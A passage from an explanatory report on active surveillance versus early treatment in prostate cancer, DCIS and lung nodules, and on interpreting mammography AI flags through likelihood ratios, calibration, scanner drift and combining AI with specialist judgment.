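The biopsies also understated some men's risk. About 77% of the men had the lowest grade of cancer on biopsy. But among the 488 who had their prostates removed within a year, pathologists examining the whole organ raised the grade in about a third and found at least the second-lowest grade in half. Of the 104 men in the trial whose cancer spread, 53 had started with the lowest grade. Waiting was therefore safer on average for men with a low biopsy grade, but doctors could not use the grade to identify the men for whom waiting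 was unsafe.

There was weak evidence that the benefit of early treatment depends on age. Among men aged 65 or over, 12 of the 205 assigned to monitoring died of prostate cancer, compared with 6 of the 200 assigned to surgery and 6 of the 204 assigned to radiotherapy. Younger men showed no advantage from early treatment. However, two earlier trials found no effect of age, and with so few deaths, the apparent effect here could easily be due to chance.

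ProtecT's biggest limitation today is its age. The investigators recruited men before doctors routinely used modern prostate MRI to find suspicious areas and target biopsies at them. Such imaging should detect more of the higher-grade cancers at the start, which would make monitoring safer for the remaining men. The trial's 15-year outcomes also come from men who were diagnosed without the kind of scan that AI now reads.

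### Ductal carcinoma in situ

In ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells fill the milk ducts of the breast but have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Only some of these lesions become invasive cancer. *Trends in Nonsurgical Management for Low-Risk, Hormone Receptor–Positive Ductal Carcinoma In Situ* cites studies in which 20% to 40% of untreated cases progressed within ten years. Semba, Childs and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging endocrine sensitivity in ER-positive DCIS*, give a range of 25% to 60% over 9 to 24 years and warn that the estimates come from small groups of women. Surgeons remove nearly all DCIS, so few women have been followed without an operation.

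COMET, an American trial, tested whether women with low-risk DCIS could safely wait by randomising 957 of them to monitoring or standard care, which meant surgery, sometimes followed by radiotherapy or hormone-blocking drugs. *Imaging Ductal Carcinoma In Situ in the Era of De-Escalation* reports that at two years, 4.2% of the monitoring group and 5.9% of the standard-care group had invasive cancer in the same breast. This result met the investigators' preset standard for calling monitoring no worse than standard care.

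The women assigned to surgery had slightly more invasive cancers diagnosed because surgery immediately finds cancers that the needle biopsy missed. A biopsy samples only part of a lesion, so it can miss an invasive cancer next to the DCIS. Monitoring finds such a cancer only when it has grown enough to show on a mammogram. The two-year figures therefore mostly reflect cancers that were there from the start, and little of the progression that monitoring is supposed to catch.

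Thorat (2025) argues in *COMETgazing* that two years is too short to tell whether waiting lets DCIS become invasive. In an older trial of DCIS, invasive cancers took a median of 4.9 years to appear among women who had surgery and no further treatment. Thorat also suggests that some of the hidden invasive cancers may grow very slowly or regress, which would mean that surgeons overdiagnose invasive cancer as well as DCIS. That is possible, but the gap between 4.2% and 5.9% is weak evidence for it, because chance or slower detection would also produce that gap.

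Cancer Health reported that quality of life, anxiety, depression and symptoms followed similar courses in both COMET groups for two years. Monitoring evidently did not leave women much more anxious on average. But nearly half the women assigned to surgery had not had it when the investigators analysed the results. This made the groups more alike, so the comparison may understate how much surgery harms the women who have it. Semba and colleagues list chronic pain and changes in body image among the harms of surgery, and scarring of the breast tissue and, rarely, a second cancer among those of radiotherapy.

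### The same Dutch results, counted two ways

The LORD trial, a larger study of low-risk DCIS in the Netherlands, reported early results in March 2026. Its investigators had randomised only 73 women when they found that too few would accept random assignment, so they let later participants choose. Of these, 1,025 chose active surveillance and 330 chose treatment. None took hormone-blocking drugs. The median follow-up was 23 months.

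| Invasive cancer in the same breast | Surgery group (363 women) | Surveillance group (1,060 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out cancers found at the first operation | 4 (1%) | 63 (6%) |
| Including them | 33 (9%) | 63 (6%) |

The first row is the trial's planned comparison. The second row appears in *Early results from a trial of active surveillance for low-risk DCIS*, a press release from EORTC, a European cancer research organisation, in which the investigators call the results "reassuring". The abstract, reproduced in Audio Journal of Oncology's *‘Lord’ Trial Finds Active Surveillance for Estrogen-Receptor-Positive, HER2-Negative, Grade 1–2 DCIS* (2026), adds that the safety board advised the investigators to stop recruiting for futility, based on the planned comparison. This means the trial had little chance of showing what they set out to show.

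Both counts are correct, but each is unfair to one of the groups. The first leaves out 29 invasive cancers that women in the surgery group already had when they joined, but includes similar cancers in the surveillance group whenever they were found. The second includes all the hidden cancers in the surgery group but only those found so far in the surveillance group. If the surveillance group had started with the same share of hidden cancers (8%), about 85 of its 1,060 women would have had one. Doctors have found 63 cancers in that group, all of which could have been there at the start, though many could also be new.

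Even the 8% may not apply to other women, because most of the women in the trial chose their own group, and those with more worrying lesions may have preferred an operation. The invasive tumours found under surveillance averaged 9 mm, against 6 mm in the surgery group, and were no more aggressive. This suggests that the delay did little harm to most of the women who turned out to have invasive cancer. But it doesn't justify the Audio Journal of Oncology's headline, which calls surveillance "Just As Effective as Standard Therapy", because the investigators set the main endpoint at ten years and are still following the women.

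A Japanese trial, LORETTA, gives more reason for caution. All the women took the hormone-blocking drug tamoxifen, and none had surgery at the outset. After a median follow-up of three years, the investigators estimated that 9.8% would have invasive cancer in the same breast by five years, above the 7% limit they had set. The uncertainty range was 5.2% to 16.1%, so the true rate could be above or below the limit. Because the trial had no surgery group for comparison, it can't show how many of these cancers immediate surgery would have found.

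### Short waits for findings without a diagnosis

A specialist who wants to repeat a scan in three or six months is proposing a much shorter wait than the one in ProtecT, for a patient who probably has no cancer. The evidence on such waits is more limited, but it is more directly relevant to the specialist's question.

The 0.91% cancer rate for BI-RADS category 3 breast findings suggests that about nine of every 1,000 women with a "probably benign" finding have cancer. The timing that Berg and colleagues reported suggests that doctors diagnose at least five of those nine by the first repeat scan. Biopsying all 1,000 women immediately would spare nine of them a delay, usually a short one, but 991 would have a needle biopsy for a benign lesion.

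Those figures show when doctors found the cancers but not whether the wait made any of them harder to cure. Gould and colleagues ran a randomised trial comparing more and less intensive follow-up of lung nodules. With less intensive follow-up, 1.5% of patients had lung cancer and 36.3% of the tumours were larger than 20 mm; with more intensive follow-up, the figures were 1.4% and 27.7%. If the tumours with a recorded size were typical, there were about 5.4 of these larger tumours per 1,000 patients with less intensive follow-up and 3.9 with more, so less frequent scanning would let one or two more tumours per 1,000 patients grow past 20 mm before diagnosis.

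Growing past 20 mm does not by itself move a lung tumour out of stage I, the earliest stage of invasive disease. The harm is the added chance that the tumour has spread by then, which size alone does not measure. For patients with lung cancer, the extra risk of a larger tumour was nearly 9 percentage points, and this is the relevant figure for the benefit of acting early. The figure of one or two per 1,000 is small mainly because so few of the nodules were cancer.

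The prostate results cannot make up for missing evidence on other organs. Prostate cancer found by a PSA test often takes more than a decade to cause harm, so a six-month delay takes up little of that time. Many lung cancers grow faster. ProtecT measured the benefit of waiting only in prostate cancer, so it is not evidence for watching a lung nodule.

### When a correct flag leads to unnecessary treatment

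In ProtecT's monitoring group, 107 of the 124 deaths were not attributed to prostate cancer. Some of those men must have died of something else before their cancer could have troubled them. These men were overdiagnosed, which differs from a false positive because the pathologist correctly identified malignant cells.

Nobody can tell at the time whether a patient has been overdiagnosed, and once surgeons remove the cancer, nobody can learn how it would have developed. The evidence therefore comes from whole populations. Semba and colleagues report that DCIS made up about 2% of the breast lesions found by screening before 1985 and makes up 15% to 25% now. The number of invasive cancers diagnosed at stages 3 and 4 has not fallen to match, as it should have if all that DCIS would have become dangerous. Pathologists have also found unsuspected DCIS in more than 10% of breast tissue samples from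 women who died of other causes.

Imaging AI has this problem too because of how it is trained. Developers typically show the software thousands of scans, each labelled with a biopsy result or with the absence of cancer after some years of follow-up. The software learns to give high scores to images that resemble those labelled "cancer". A DCIS that would have stayed in the duct for 40 years has the same label as one that would have become invasive within two, so the training doesn't reward the software for telling them apart. The score may still track danger to some extent if dangerous cancers happen to look more suspicious, but that has to be tested, and high accuracy in detecting cancer doesn't establish it.

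In the lesion example, the AI flags 80 of every 100 cancers. If half of the cancers are harmless and the AI flags both kinds equally often, 40 of those 80 flags are for cancers that needed no treatment, yet all 40 count toward the AI's sensitivity. The specialist who wants to wait may accept that the lesion could well be cancer and doubt only that finding it now would help, and statistics on how accurately the AI detects cancer can't resolve that disagreement.

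The argument has limits, because specialists cannot tell which cancers are harmless either. In the ProtecT trial, half of the men whose cancer spread had the lowest grade at the start. A doctor who tells every man with lowest-grade cancer that it would probably never have mattered will be right about most of them but badly wrong about a few.

More sensitive software could add to overdiagnosis in screening if the extra cancers it finds are mostly harmless. Investigators in the Swedish MASAI trial of AI-supported mammography checked for this indirectly using interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screen and the next. If the extra cancers found at screening would soon have caused symptoms, fewer interval cancers should follow.

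### Teaching software to predict progression

An AI trained on what happened to patients, instead of on their biopsies, would estimate how likely a lesion is to do harm if left untreated. That is much closer to what clinicians need to know when deciding whether to treat. But it is hard to choose which outcome the AI should predict, because each candidate has a problem that can be seen in ProtecT's monitoring group.

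| Outcome a model could learn to predict | Monitored men affected | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to surgery or radiotherapy | 333 of 545 (61%) | Partly reflects anxiety |
| Clinical progression | 141 of 545 (26%) | Often rests on a subjective examination |
| Metastases | 51 of 545 (9%) | Many of these men do not die of the cancer |
| Death from prostate cancer | 17 of 545 (3%) | Very few cases after 15 years |

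A model trained on the first outcome would partly learn which men and doctors lose patience. The second outcome, a move to a higher tumour stage, is better, but Hamdy and colleagues warn that many of the monitored men who were restaged this way were restaged because of a rectal examination or a CT scan, both weak grounds for starting treatment. Death matters most, but 17 deaths are far too few to train an imaging model on, and by the time a trial has recorded enough, hospitals will have replaced the scanners that produced its images.

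Predictions of upgrading can be checked sooner. Surgeons upgrade a lesion when the operation reveals something worse than the biopsy did, such as invasive cancer where the biopsy found only DCIS. This happened to 29 of the 363 women in LORD's surgery group. Semba and colleagues describe two trials in which women took a hormonal drug before surgery. Surgeons found invasive cancer in 11 of 90 women in one trial and 6 of 59 in the other. A model that predicted upgrading well could help steer such women away from surveillance.

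Upgrading describes what is already in the breast, so a model could predict it accurately without predicting whether the lesion will progress. Researchers also see upgrading only in patients who have surgery. If surgeons operate mainly on the lesions that worry them, a model trained on those patients may give poor estimates for women considering surveillance, whose lesions worried their doctors less.

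Treatment causes a similar problem for every outcome in the table. When a man switches from monitoring to surgery after three years, nobody learns whether his cancer would have spread by year ten without it. Leaving such men out of the training data removes many of those whose cancers looked most threatening. Counting them as free of metastases is worse, because it trains the model to rate cancers that alarm doctors as safe. Statistical methods can partly correct for this if researchers know why each man was treated.

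Changes on a scan can also mislead. In the second of the two trials, 79 women took the drug letrozole for six months before surgery, and the typical lesion shrank by about 70% on MRI. Among the 59 women whose surgical results Semba and colleagues tabulate, 9 had no DCIS left and 6 had invasive cancer. Software that tracked lesion volume would have reported a good response in most of these women, and some would have been falsely reassured. No one has yet shown that such shrinkage prevents invasive cancer later.

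The measurements doctors already have do not predict much better. In a pooled study of more than 47,000 women with DCIS, cited by Semba and colleagues, Schmitz and colleagues linked lesion size and surgical margins to later disease in the same breast. The differences in risk were modest, and such features poorly distinguished women who would relapse from those who would not. Semba and colleagues conclude that no marker is yet robust enough to guide decisions about reducing treatment for women with DCIS, and Hamdy and colleagues likewise call for better prediction tools for prostate cancer.

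A model that predicts progression would need to pass a harder test than a detection model before specialists should use it to choose between waiting and treating. Developers would need to test it at hospitals that contributed no training data, in patients who remained untreated long enough for any progression to appear. Even an accurate model might not improve care. To find out, investigators would have to randomise patients so that doctors see the prediction for only half of them, then compare how many patients in each group avoided surgery and how many had cancers that advanced.

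## What an AI flag says about one patient

Current imaging AI detects cancer but does not predict how it will progress, so a flag mainly informs one part of the treatment decision, the probability that the lesion is cancer. Developers publish the AI's sensitivity and specificity, which they measure in people whose diagnosis they already know. A clinician knows the AI's result but not the diagnosis. The clinician can calculate the probability of cancer with Bayes' rule, which combines the published figures with how common cancer is among similar patients.

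### From accuracy to probability

The earlier net benefit calculation used 1,000 example lesions, 100 of them cancers. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, the AI gives these results for the same lesions.

| | Cancer | Benign | Total | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags | 80 | 135 | 215 | 37% |
| AI does not flag | 20 | 765 | 785 | 2.5% |

A flag raises the chance of cancer from 10% to 37%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 2.5%. Most flagged lesions are still benign because benign lesions outnumber cancerous ones nine to one overall.

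A quicker way to do the same sum uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a given result occurs in people with cancer than in people without it. For a flag, this is 80% divided by 15%, or 5.3. For no flag, it is 20% divided by 85%, or 0.24. The rule works on odds instead of probabilities:

odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 5.3 gives odds of 0.593, which is a probability of 37% (0.593 / 1.593).

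If biopsy is impossible, the flag changes the decision because it raises the probability of cancer from 10% to 37%, which is above the 20% threshold for treatment. If biopsy is possible, it is the best option with or without a flag, because the probabilities in those two cases, 37% and 2.5%, are both within the range for biopsy worked out earlier. The 37% doesn't account for the specialist's own opinion, which is also evidence.

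### The same flag in a screening clinic

Perhaps 0.7% of women screened for breast cancer have it. If the same AI read mammograms from 10,000 of them with the same accuracy, it would flag 56 of the 70 women with cancer and about 1,490 of the 9,930 without. A flagged woman would have a 3.6% chance of cancer, a tenth of the chance for the example lesion when flagged.

| Chance of cancer beforehand | After a flag | After no flag |
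|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| 2% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 37% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 70% | 9% |

A flag takes a lesion past the 20% treatment threshold only if the chance of cancer was already above about 4.5%.

The last column shows why a high percentage of correct negative results can be a poor measure of how well an AI detects cancer. In screening, 99.8% of the women this AI left unflagged would be free of cancer, even though it had missed one cancer in five. The figure would be 99.3% even if the software never flagged anyone, because so few of the women screened have cancer.

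### What "intermediate risk" meant in an American comparison

Iris Chen, Hannah Milch and colleagues at UCLA compared a commercial AI, Transpara, with the radiologists who had originally read 26,693 digital mammograms and 4,824 tomosynthesis examinations, which produce a layered, nearly three-dimensional image of the breast. The AI sorted each examination into low, intermediate or elevated risk, and a state registry showed which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year. Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025) gives these results for digital mammography.

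| | Sensitivity | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 88.6% | 7.2% |
| AI, counting only elevated risk as positive | 74.4% | 14.0% |
| AI, counting intermediate risk as well | 94.0% | 41.8% |

The pattern was similar for tomosynthesis. With intermediate risk counted as positive, the AI's sensitivity was 89.2%, and its specificity was 68.5%, compared with the radiologists' 93.7%.

*Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) reports 7,365 false positives on digital mammography in the intermediate category and 3,625 in the elevated category. These counts make it possible to calculate a likelihood ratio for each category.

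| AI category | Share of cancers | Share of cancer-free examinations | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.0% | 58.5% | 0.1 |
| Intermediate | 19.6% | 27.8% | 0.7 |
| Elevated | 74.4% | 13.7% | 5.4 |

An intermediate result was less common in women with cancer than in women without it, so a woman with that result was slightly less likely to have cancer than the average woman screened. Most people would not take "intermediate risk" to mean that. An elevated-risk result had almost the same likelihood ratio as the invented AI's flag, and about 3% of the women who received it had cancer.

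If a hospital treats both categories as a flag, the combined likelihood ratio is 2.3, which is too low for an elevated result and too high for an intermediate one. Using the separate ratios, an elevated result would raise a lesion's chance of cancer from 10% to 38%, while an intermediate result would lower it from 10% to 7%. A clinician who can see the category or the score should use it, because the flag alone groups barely suspicious cases with very suspicious ones.

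The comparison probably favors the radiologists. When a radiologist recalls a woman with cancer, doctors usually diagnose it within weeks, so the recall counts as a true positive. If only the AI flagged her, the cancer might not be diagnosed within the year, and the flag would then count as a false positive.

Chen and colleagues warned that recalls would rise sharply if radiologists felt obliged to act on every intermediate result. AuntMinnie reported no such rise at an American practice where AI rated 34.9% of 24,520 tomosynthesis examinations as intermediate risk. The recall rate was 12.8%, compared with 12.3% before the practice adopted the software, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The radiologists there evidently did not recall patients just because the AI rated them as intermediate risk.

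### Why ambiguous lesions are harder than average

The calculations so far assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same across different groups of patients, but they often change. Published figures average over easy and hard cases. Both software and people can easily identify a large mass with radiating spikes as cancer and a breast of clear fatty tissue as normal. These easy cases raise the AI's average accuracy but are weak evidence of how it performs on the lesions that make a specialist hesitate.

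Suppose the example AI was tested on a set of lesions that were half easy and half ambiguous, and that its sensitivity and specificity were both 95% on the easy lesions but 65% and 75% on the ambiguous ones. Its average sensitivity and specificity would still be 80% and 85%. But for an ambiguous lesion, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of only 2.6, so it would raise a 10% chance of cancer to 22%, barely above the treatment threshold, instead of 37%.

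Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York saw a larger drop when they tested Transpara on lesions that radiologists had sent for biopsy. They used the same version as the UCLA comparison and report results for 211 lesions, 39 of them cancer, in *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* (2025). When intermediate and elevated risk both counted as positive, sensitivity was 94.9% but specificity was 24.4%. A positive result raised the chance of cancer from 18% to 22%, rather than to the 39% expected from the accuracy measured in UCLA's tomosynthesis screening.

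The intermediate category again pointed slightly away from cancer, with 17 cancers among 117 lesions, or 15%.

Some of the drop may be specific to this group. About three-quarters of the lesions were calcifications, which are tiny and often harmless calcium deposits, and the AI did worse on these than on masses. Radiologists had also used the AI when they first read these mammograms. If they left some lesions alone because of a low score, those lesions were never biopsied, which would make the AI's specificity look worse and its sensitivity look better than they were. Still, an indeterminate finding is usually a lesion that somebody has already judged worrying, so these figures are probably more accurate for such findings than those from screening.

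The Mount Sinai researchers suggest that a low AI score could let radiologists put some calcifications in BI-RADS category 3, "probably benign", and avoid a biopsy. Their own data do not support this well. Of the 44 lesions with a low score, 2 (4.5%) were cancer, which is more than double the 2% limit for category 3. With so few lesions, the true rate could be from about 1% to 17%.

What the AI has marked also matters. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) examined Norwegian mammograms that two AI models had both scored in their top 5%. Just under 90% of mammograms with scores that high are cancer-free. In the 120 cancer-free mammograms reviewed, about 70% of the marks were on calcifications alone, compared with 25% in 120 cancers. Spiky masses accounted for 29% of the cancers and none of the false alarms. The study's design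 explains part of this contrast, because the researchers took the cancer-free group only from mammograms that both original radiologists had called normal, and few radiologists would call a spiky mass normal. Even so, a high score on a faint cluster of calcifications deserves less weight than the same score on a mass.

### What counts as cancer

Researchers also have to decide how long to follow patients before counting them as cancer-free. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 women from five services in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The AI's sensitivity was 91.3% when they counted only cancers found at that screening. It was 54.1% when they followed the women for 39 months and included interval cancers and those found at the next screening.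 Both calculations used the same software and mammograms, and specificity hardly changed.

| Cancers counted | Number | Flagged by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found at that screening | 876 | 91% |
| Interval cancers | 336 | 25% |
| Found at the next screening | 789 | 25% |

The first definition makes an AI look better because it ignores any cancer that the human readers also missed. The second counts against the AI tumours that may not have existed when the mammogram was taken. For a specialist deciding about a lesion today, the right answer is somewhere in between, and nobody can measure it exactly. The choice of definition affects how likely a flagged woman appears to be to have cancer. About 11% of the women the AI flagged had a cancer found at that screening, and about 14% had one within 39 months.

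An accuracy figure needs a time period. Two equally good products could have brochures listing sensitivities of 91% and 54% if the figures cover different periods.

### Reading a score of 40

Most flags depend on a score and an operating point. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) used software with four operating points set by the vendor. In Aberdeen, they ran it at the second most specific point to check mammograms that human readers had not recalled, and found 11 more cancers. At the most specific point, they would have found 10 of the 11 with somewhat fewer recalls.

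A cut-off can also depend on the type of finding. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, German researchers calculated that their AI's sensitivity would have risen from 88.7% to 93.0% if it had ignored low-scoring calcifications and flagged dense areas just below its usual cut-off. However, the share of flagged cases that were cancer would have fallen from about 8.3% to 6.1%.

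Mammography AI commonly reports scores from 1 to 10 or from 0 to 100, according to *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection*. A score of 40 out of 100 indicates a 40% chance of cancer only if the score is calibrated, which means that 40% of the cases scoring 40 turn out to be cancer.

An AI score shown as a percentage is not necessarily the probability that the patient has cancer. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* used software that scores each breast from 0% to 100%, and the vendor advised the researchers to treat any score above 10% as suspicious. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) describes another product, ProFound AI, which gives two scores from 0 to 100. The case score is the software's confidence that the mammogram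 shows cancer now. The other score estimates the woman's chance of being diagnosed with breast cancer within two years, and the vendor classes 1.6% or more as "high", so a score of 2 is high on this scale even though it would be near the bottom of the case score range.

The same score can also mean a different probability of cancer in different patients. In the Mount Sinai study, Transpara's elevated category started at a score of 75, and 40% of the biopsied lesions in that category were cancer. In UCLA's screening population, the cancer rate in the elevated category was about 3%.

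Suppose a developer calibrated a score perfectly on a set of images in which half the patients had cancer. In that set, a score of 40 would mean a 40% chance of cancer, down from 50% before the test. That lowers the odds from 1 to 0.67, a likelihood ratio of 0.67. The same score would lower the chance of cancer from 10% to 7% for the example lesion, and from 0.7% to 0.5% in screening. A clinician who read the score as a 40% chance of cancer would operate because of a result that was mildly reassuring.

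Before relying on a score of 40, a clinician needs to know what event the score predicts, over what period, and how common cancer was in the patients used to calibrate it. The clinician also needs to know whether those patients had lesions similar to this patient's and were imaged on similar scanners. Kelly and colleagues found that the scores from Google's system were not perfectly calibrated as probabilities of disease, and they suggest adding a separate calibration model.

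A hospital can check how often cancer occurs in each band of AI scores by counting the cancers among its past cases. This takes a lot of cases because few of them are cancers. At UCLA, the intermediate category contained more than 7,000 mammograms but only around 30 cancers.

### When the mammography machine changes

An AI's calibration may become outdated within a year. In the same NHS data, Kelly and colleagues found that the AI would have recalled 6.3% of women screened on an older model of Hologic machine and 10.9% of those screened on a newer one. Women were not randomly assigned to machines, so some of the gap could reflect differences between the women.

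The researchers then ran the AI in the background at 12 London screening sites, without affecting anyone's care. They had set its cut-offs using mammograms from about eight years earlier. After two weeks, they checked the recall rates and raised the cut-offs.

| | AI recall rate, first two weeks | First human reader | AI recall rate after the change | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
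| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The target was for the AI to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. At the second service, its recall rate was still well above that limit after the adjustment. Because fewer than 1% of the women in the deployment had cancer, nearly all the extra recalls would have been false positives.

Kelly and colleagues blame newer machines, human readers who had become more sparing with recalls since the older data were collected, and a mix of women that varied from week to week. The AI still scored a breast with cancer higher than one without in about 98% of comparisons, the same as in the older data, but its scores had shifted relative to the cut-off. Resetting the cut-off can largely correct that shift.

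A clinician looking at a flag would not have noticed any of this. If a new scanner increased the example AI's false positives in the same proportion, from 15% to 26% of benign lesions, and the AI still flagged 80% of cancers, the chance that a flagged lesion was cancer would fall from 37% to 25%.

The team could use only recall rates as a warning sign, because two weeks is too short to learn who has cancer. Even the whole deployment included only 73 screen-detected cancers among 9,266 women, too few to show whether the AI was missing more than it should. The Aberdeen team avoided the problem by freezing all changes to its mammography machines during the study, but an earlier change to the machines' software may already have had an effect. The AI flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in older data from the same site, and de Vries and colleagues had no time for the recalibration the vendor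 recommended.

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a companion to the London study, the developer chose each centre's operating point using 10,000 of that centre's own cases. That is a sensible way to start, though a centre would have to repeat this whenever its equipment changed.

### A high score with nothing visible

When radiologists dismiss an AI flag, they can usually see what the AI marked and have a reason to discount it. In Aberdeen, readers took a second look at 1,345 mammograms that the AI had flagged and routine reading had not, and again decided against recalling 1,290 of the women. They gave "no lesions seen" as the reason for only 2.4% of these. In more than half, the breast looked the same as on an earlier mammogram, and in 30% the marked area had benign features.

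When nothing abnormal is visible on the image, the score may be a false alarm, or the AI may have picked up a cancer too faint for people to notice. The AI may also be responding to a general pattern in the breast that is associated with a higher risk of future cancer, even if it was designed only to detect existing cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection*, such a system's scores predicted cancer four to six years ahead at least as well as established risk calculators.

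A 2026 review led by UCLA researchers examined how commercial AI performs on mammograms taken before an interval cancer. According to UCLA Health's *AI may help identify breast cancers missed by mammograms*, AI retrospectively detected about 5% to 78% of interval cancers, depending on the study, the software and the method. In one study, 23.1% of women who later had an interval cancer had received the AI's highest score three screening rounds before diagnosis, and 39.4% had received it at the last round before diagnosis.

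To turn those percentages into a probability of cancer, we need to know what share of healthy women also got the highest score. If that share were 10%, the earlier score would have a likelihood ratio of 2.3 and raise a 0.7% chance of cancer to 1.6%.

Subelack and colleagues had radiologists re-examine the mammograms of 119 women in Switzerland with interval cancers. In 37, the radiologists now saw something that warranted further tests, and the AI had given 51% of these a case score of 50 or more. In the other 82 they still saw nothing, and 13.4% had a score that high. The share was also 13.4% in the vendor's own reference group of women without cancer. When nothing was visible on a mammogram, then, a score of 50 or more had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and carried no information about whether the woman had cancer. Subelack and colleagues are more optimistic and count these high scores as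 a sign that AI can find risk where radiologists see nothing. The data cannot rule that out, because only 11 of the 82 women had high scores and the reference group came from elsewhere.

There is better evidence that AI sometimes responds to a real cancer that radiologists cannot see. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* (2026), Martiniussen's team studied 61 women whose cancers were found at screening and whose two previous mammograms had both scored in the top 10% on at least one of two AI models. On mammograms taken four years before diagnosis, radiologists who knew where the cancer later appeared could find no feature there in 44 of the 61 women. Yet each model had marked the right place in about six out of ten of the women it had scored highly. Ten of one model's 26 correct marks were in places where the radiologists saw nothing.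 But the team studied only women who went on to have cancer, so the results do not show how often similar marks appear in women who never develop it.

Google's AI flagged a quarter of the interval cancers in the NHS study, but it marked the lesion itself in only 58% of those. A specialist assessing a visible lesion on a flagged mammogram should check that the AI marked that lesion before raising their estimate of the probability that it is cancer.

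With no lesion to biopsy, the realistic options are extra imaging, such as MRI, or an earlier repeat mammogram. The UCLA reviewers say it is not yet clear how clinicians should respond, because further imaging could find some cancers sooner but would also lead to false positives, unnecessary procedures and overdiagnosis. Fiona Gilbert, a radiologist at the University of Cambridge, told RSNA that calling back the 20% of British women with the highest predicted risk would require capacity for 440,000 extra scans a year.

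## Combining the AI's opinion with one's own

The 37% chance of cancer after the AI's flag doesn't account for the specialist's opinion that the example lesion is probably benign. The specialist calls 30% of cancers and 75% of benign lesions "probably benign", so this opinion has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 (30% divided by 75%).

### If the two opinions err independently

The simplest way to use both opinions is to multiply the odds by both likelihood ratios:

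odds after both = odds before × AI's likelihood ratio × specialist's likelihood ratio

For the example lesion, the odds are 0.111 × 5.33 × 0.4, or 0.237, a 19% chance of cancer. The order makes no difference. If the specialist's opinion is applied first, it lowers the chance from 10% to 4%, and the flag then raises it to 19%.

| Chance of cancer | Specialist suspects cancer | Specialist says probably benign |
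|---|---|---|
| AI flags | 62% | 19% |
| AI does not flag | 7% | 1% |

If biopsy is impossible, the specialist is right to wait when only the AI flags a lesion, because the 19% chance of cancer is just under the 20% threshold for treatment. The specialist should also wait when they suspect cancer in a lesion the AI doesn't flag, because the chance is then only 7%. The chance is higher in the first case because the AI is more accurate than the specialist.

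The rule is correct only if the specialist and the AI err independently. The specialist must be no more likely to miss a cancer that the AI misses than one it catches, and no more suspicious of a benign lesion that the AI flags than of one it doesn't.

### When both read the same image

When the AI and the clinician read the same scan, their errors are unlikely to be independent. Dense tissue can hide a tumour from both, and both can mistake a benign scar with spiky edges for cancer. Sensitivity and specificity do not show how often they make the same mistake, because researchers measure them for each reader separately.

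Suppose a hospital counted how often, in its past cases, the AI flagged a lesion that the specialist had called probably benign. The table shows three possible results. The AI's sensitivity and specificity are the same in all three, and so are the specialist's.

| Pattern of errors | Share of cancers with this disagreement | Share of benign lesions with it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
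| Independent | 24% | 11.25% | 2.1 | 19% |
| Mostly shared false alarms | 20% | 6.25% | 3.2 | 26% |
| Mostly shared misses | 16% | 9.25% | 1.7 | 16% |

If the AI and the specialist mostly share false alarms, the specialist also suspects more than half of the benign lesions that the AI wrongly flags. An AI flag that the specialist disputes is then less likely to be a false alarm, and the chance of cancer is 26%. If they mostly share misses, the AI catches fewer of the cancers that the specialist overlooks, and the chance is 16%. Without a biopsy, a 26% chance favours treatment, while a 16% chance favours waiting.

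The accuracy figures alone are compatible with any chance of cancer from 7% to 100% after this disagreement. The chance would be 100% if the specialist also suspected every benign lesion that the AI flagged, because every lesion flagged only by the AI would then be cancer. Knowing that the two opinions overlap, and discounting one of them accordingly, is therefore not enough.

Overlap has a more predictable effect when the two agree, since the second opinion adds less than it appears to.

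| Pattern of errors | Both suspect cancer | Both think it benign |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 62% | 1.0% |
| Mostly shared false alarms | 43% | 1.6% |
| Mostly shared misses | 55% | 2.3% |

The effect can be much larger for rare diseases. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two flags mean an 83.1% chance if the doctor's and the AI's errors are independent. But if half of the doctor's false alarms were in people the AI also wrongly flagged, two flags would mean only about a 9% chance.

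The pattern of errors also determines the best policy for a hospital that cannot biopsy lesions. The earlier comparison was between following the AI, which had a net benefit of 0.046, and following the specialist. With both opinions, the hospital could instead treat only the lesions that the AI and the specialist both flag as suspected cancer.

| Pattern of errors | Treat whenever the AI flags | Treat only if both suspect cancer |
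|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| Mostly shared false alarms | 0.046 | 0.040 |
| Mostly shared misses | 0.046 | 0.051 |

If the AI and the specialist mostly raise the same false alarms, the hospital does better to treat a patient the AI has flagged, even when the specialist has doubts. In the other two patterns, it does better to let the specialist overrule the AI's flag.

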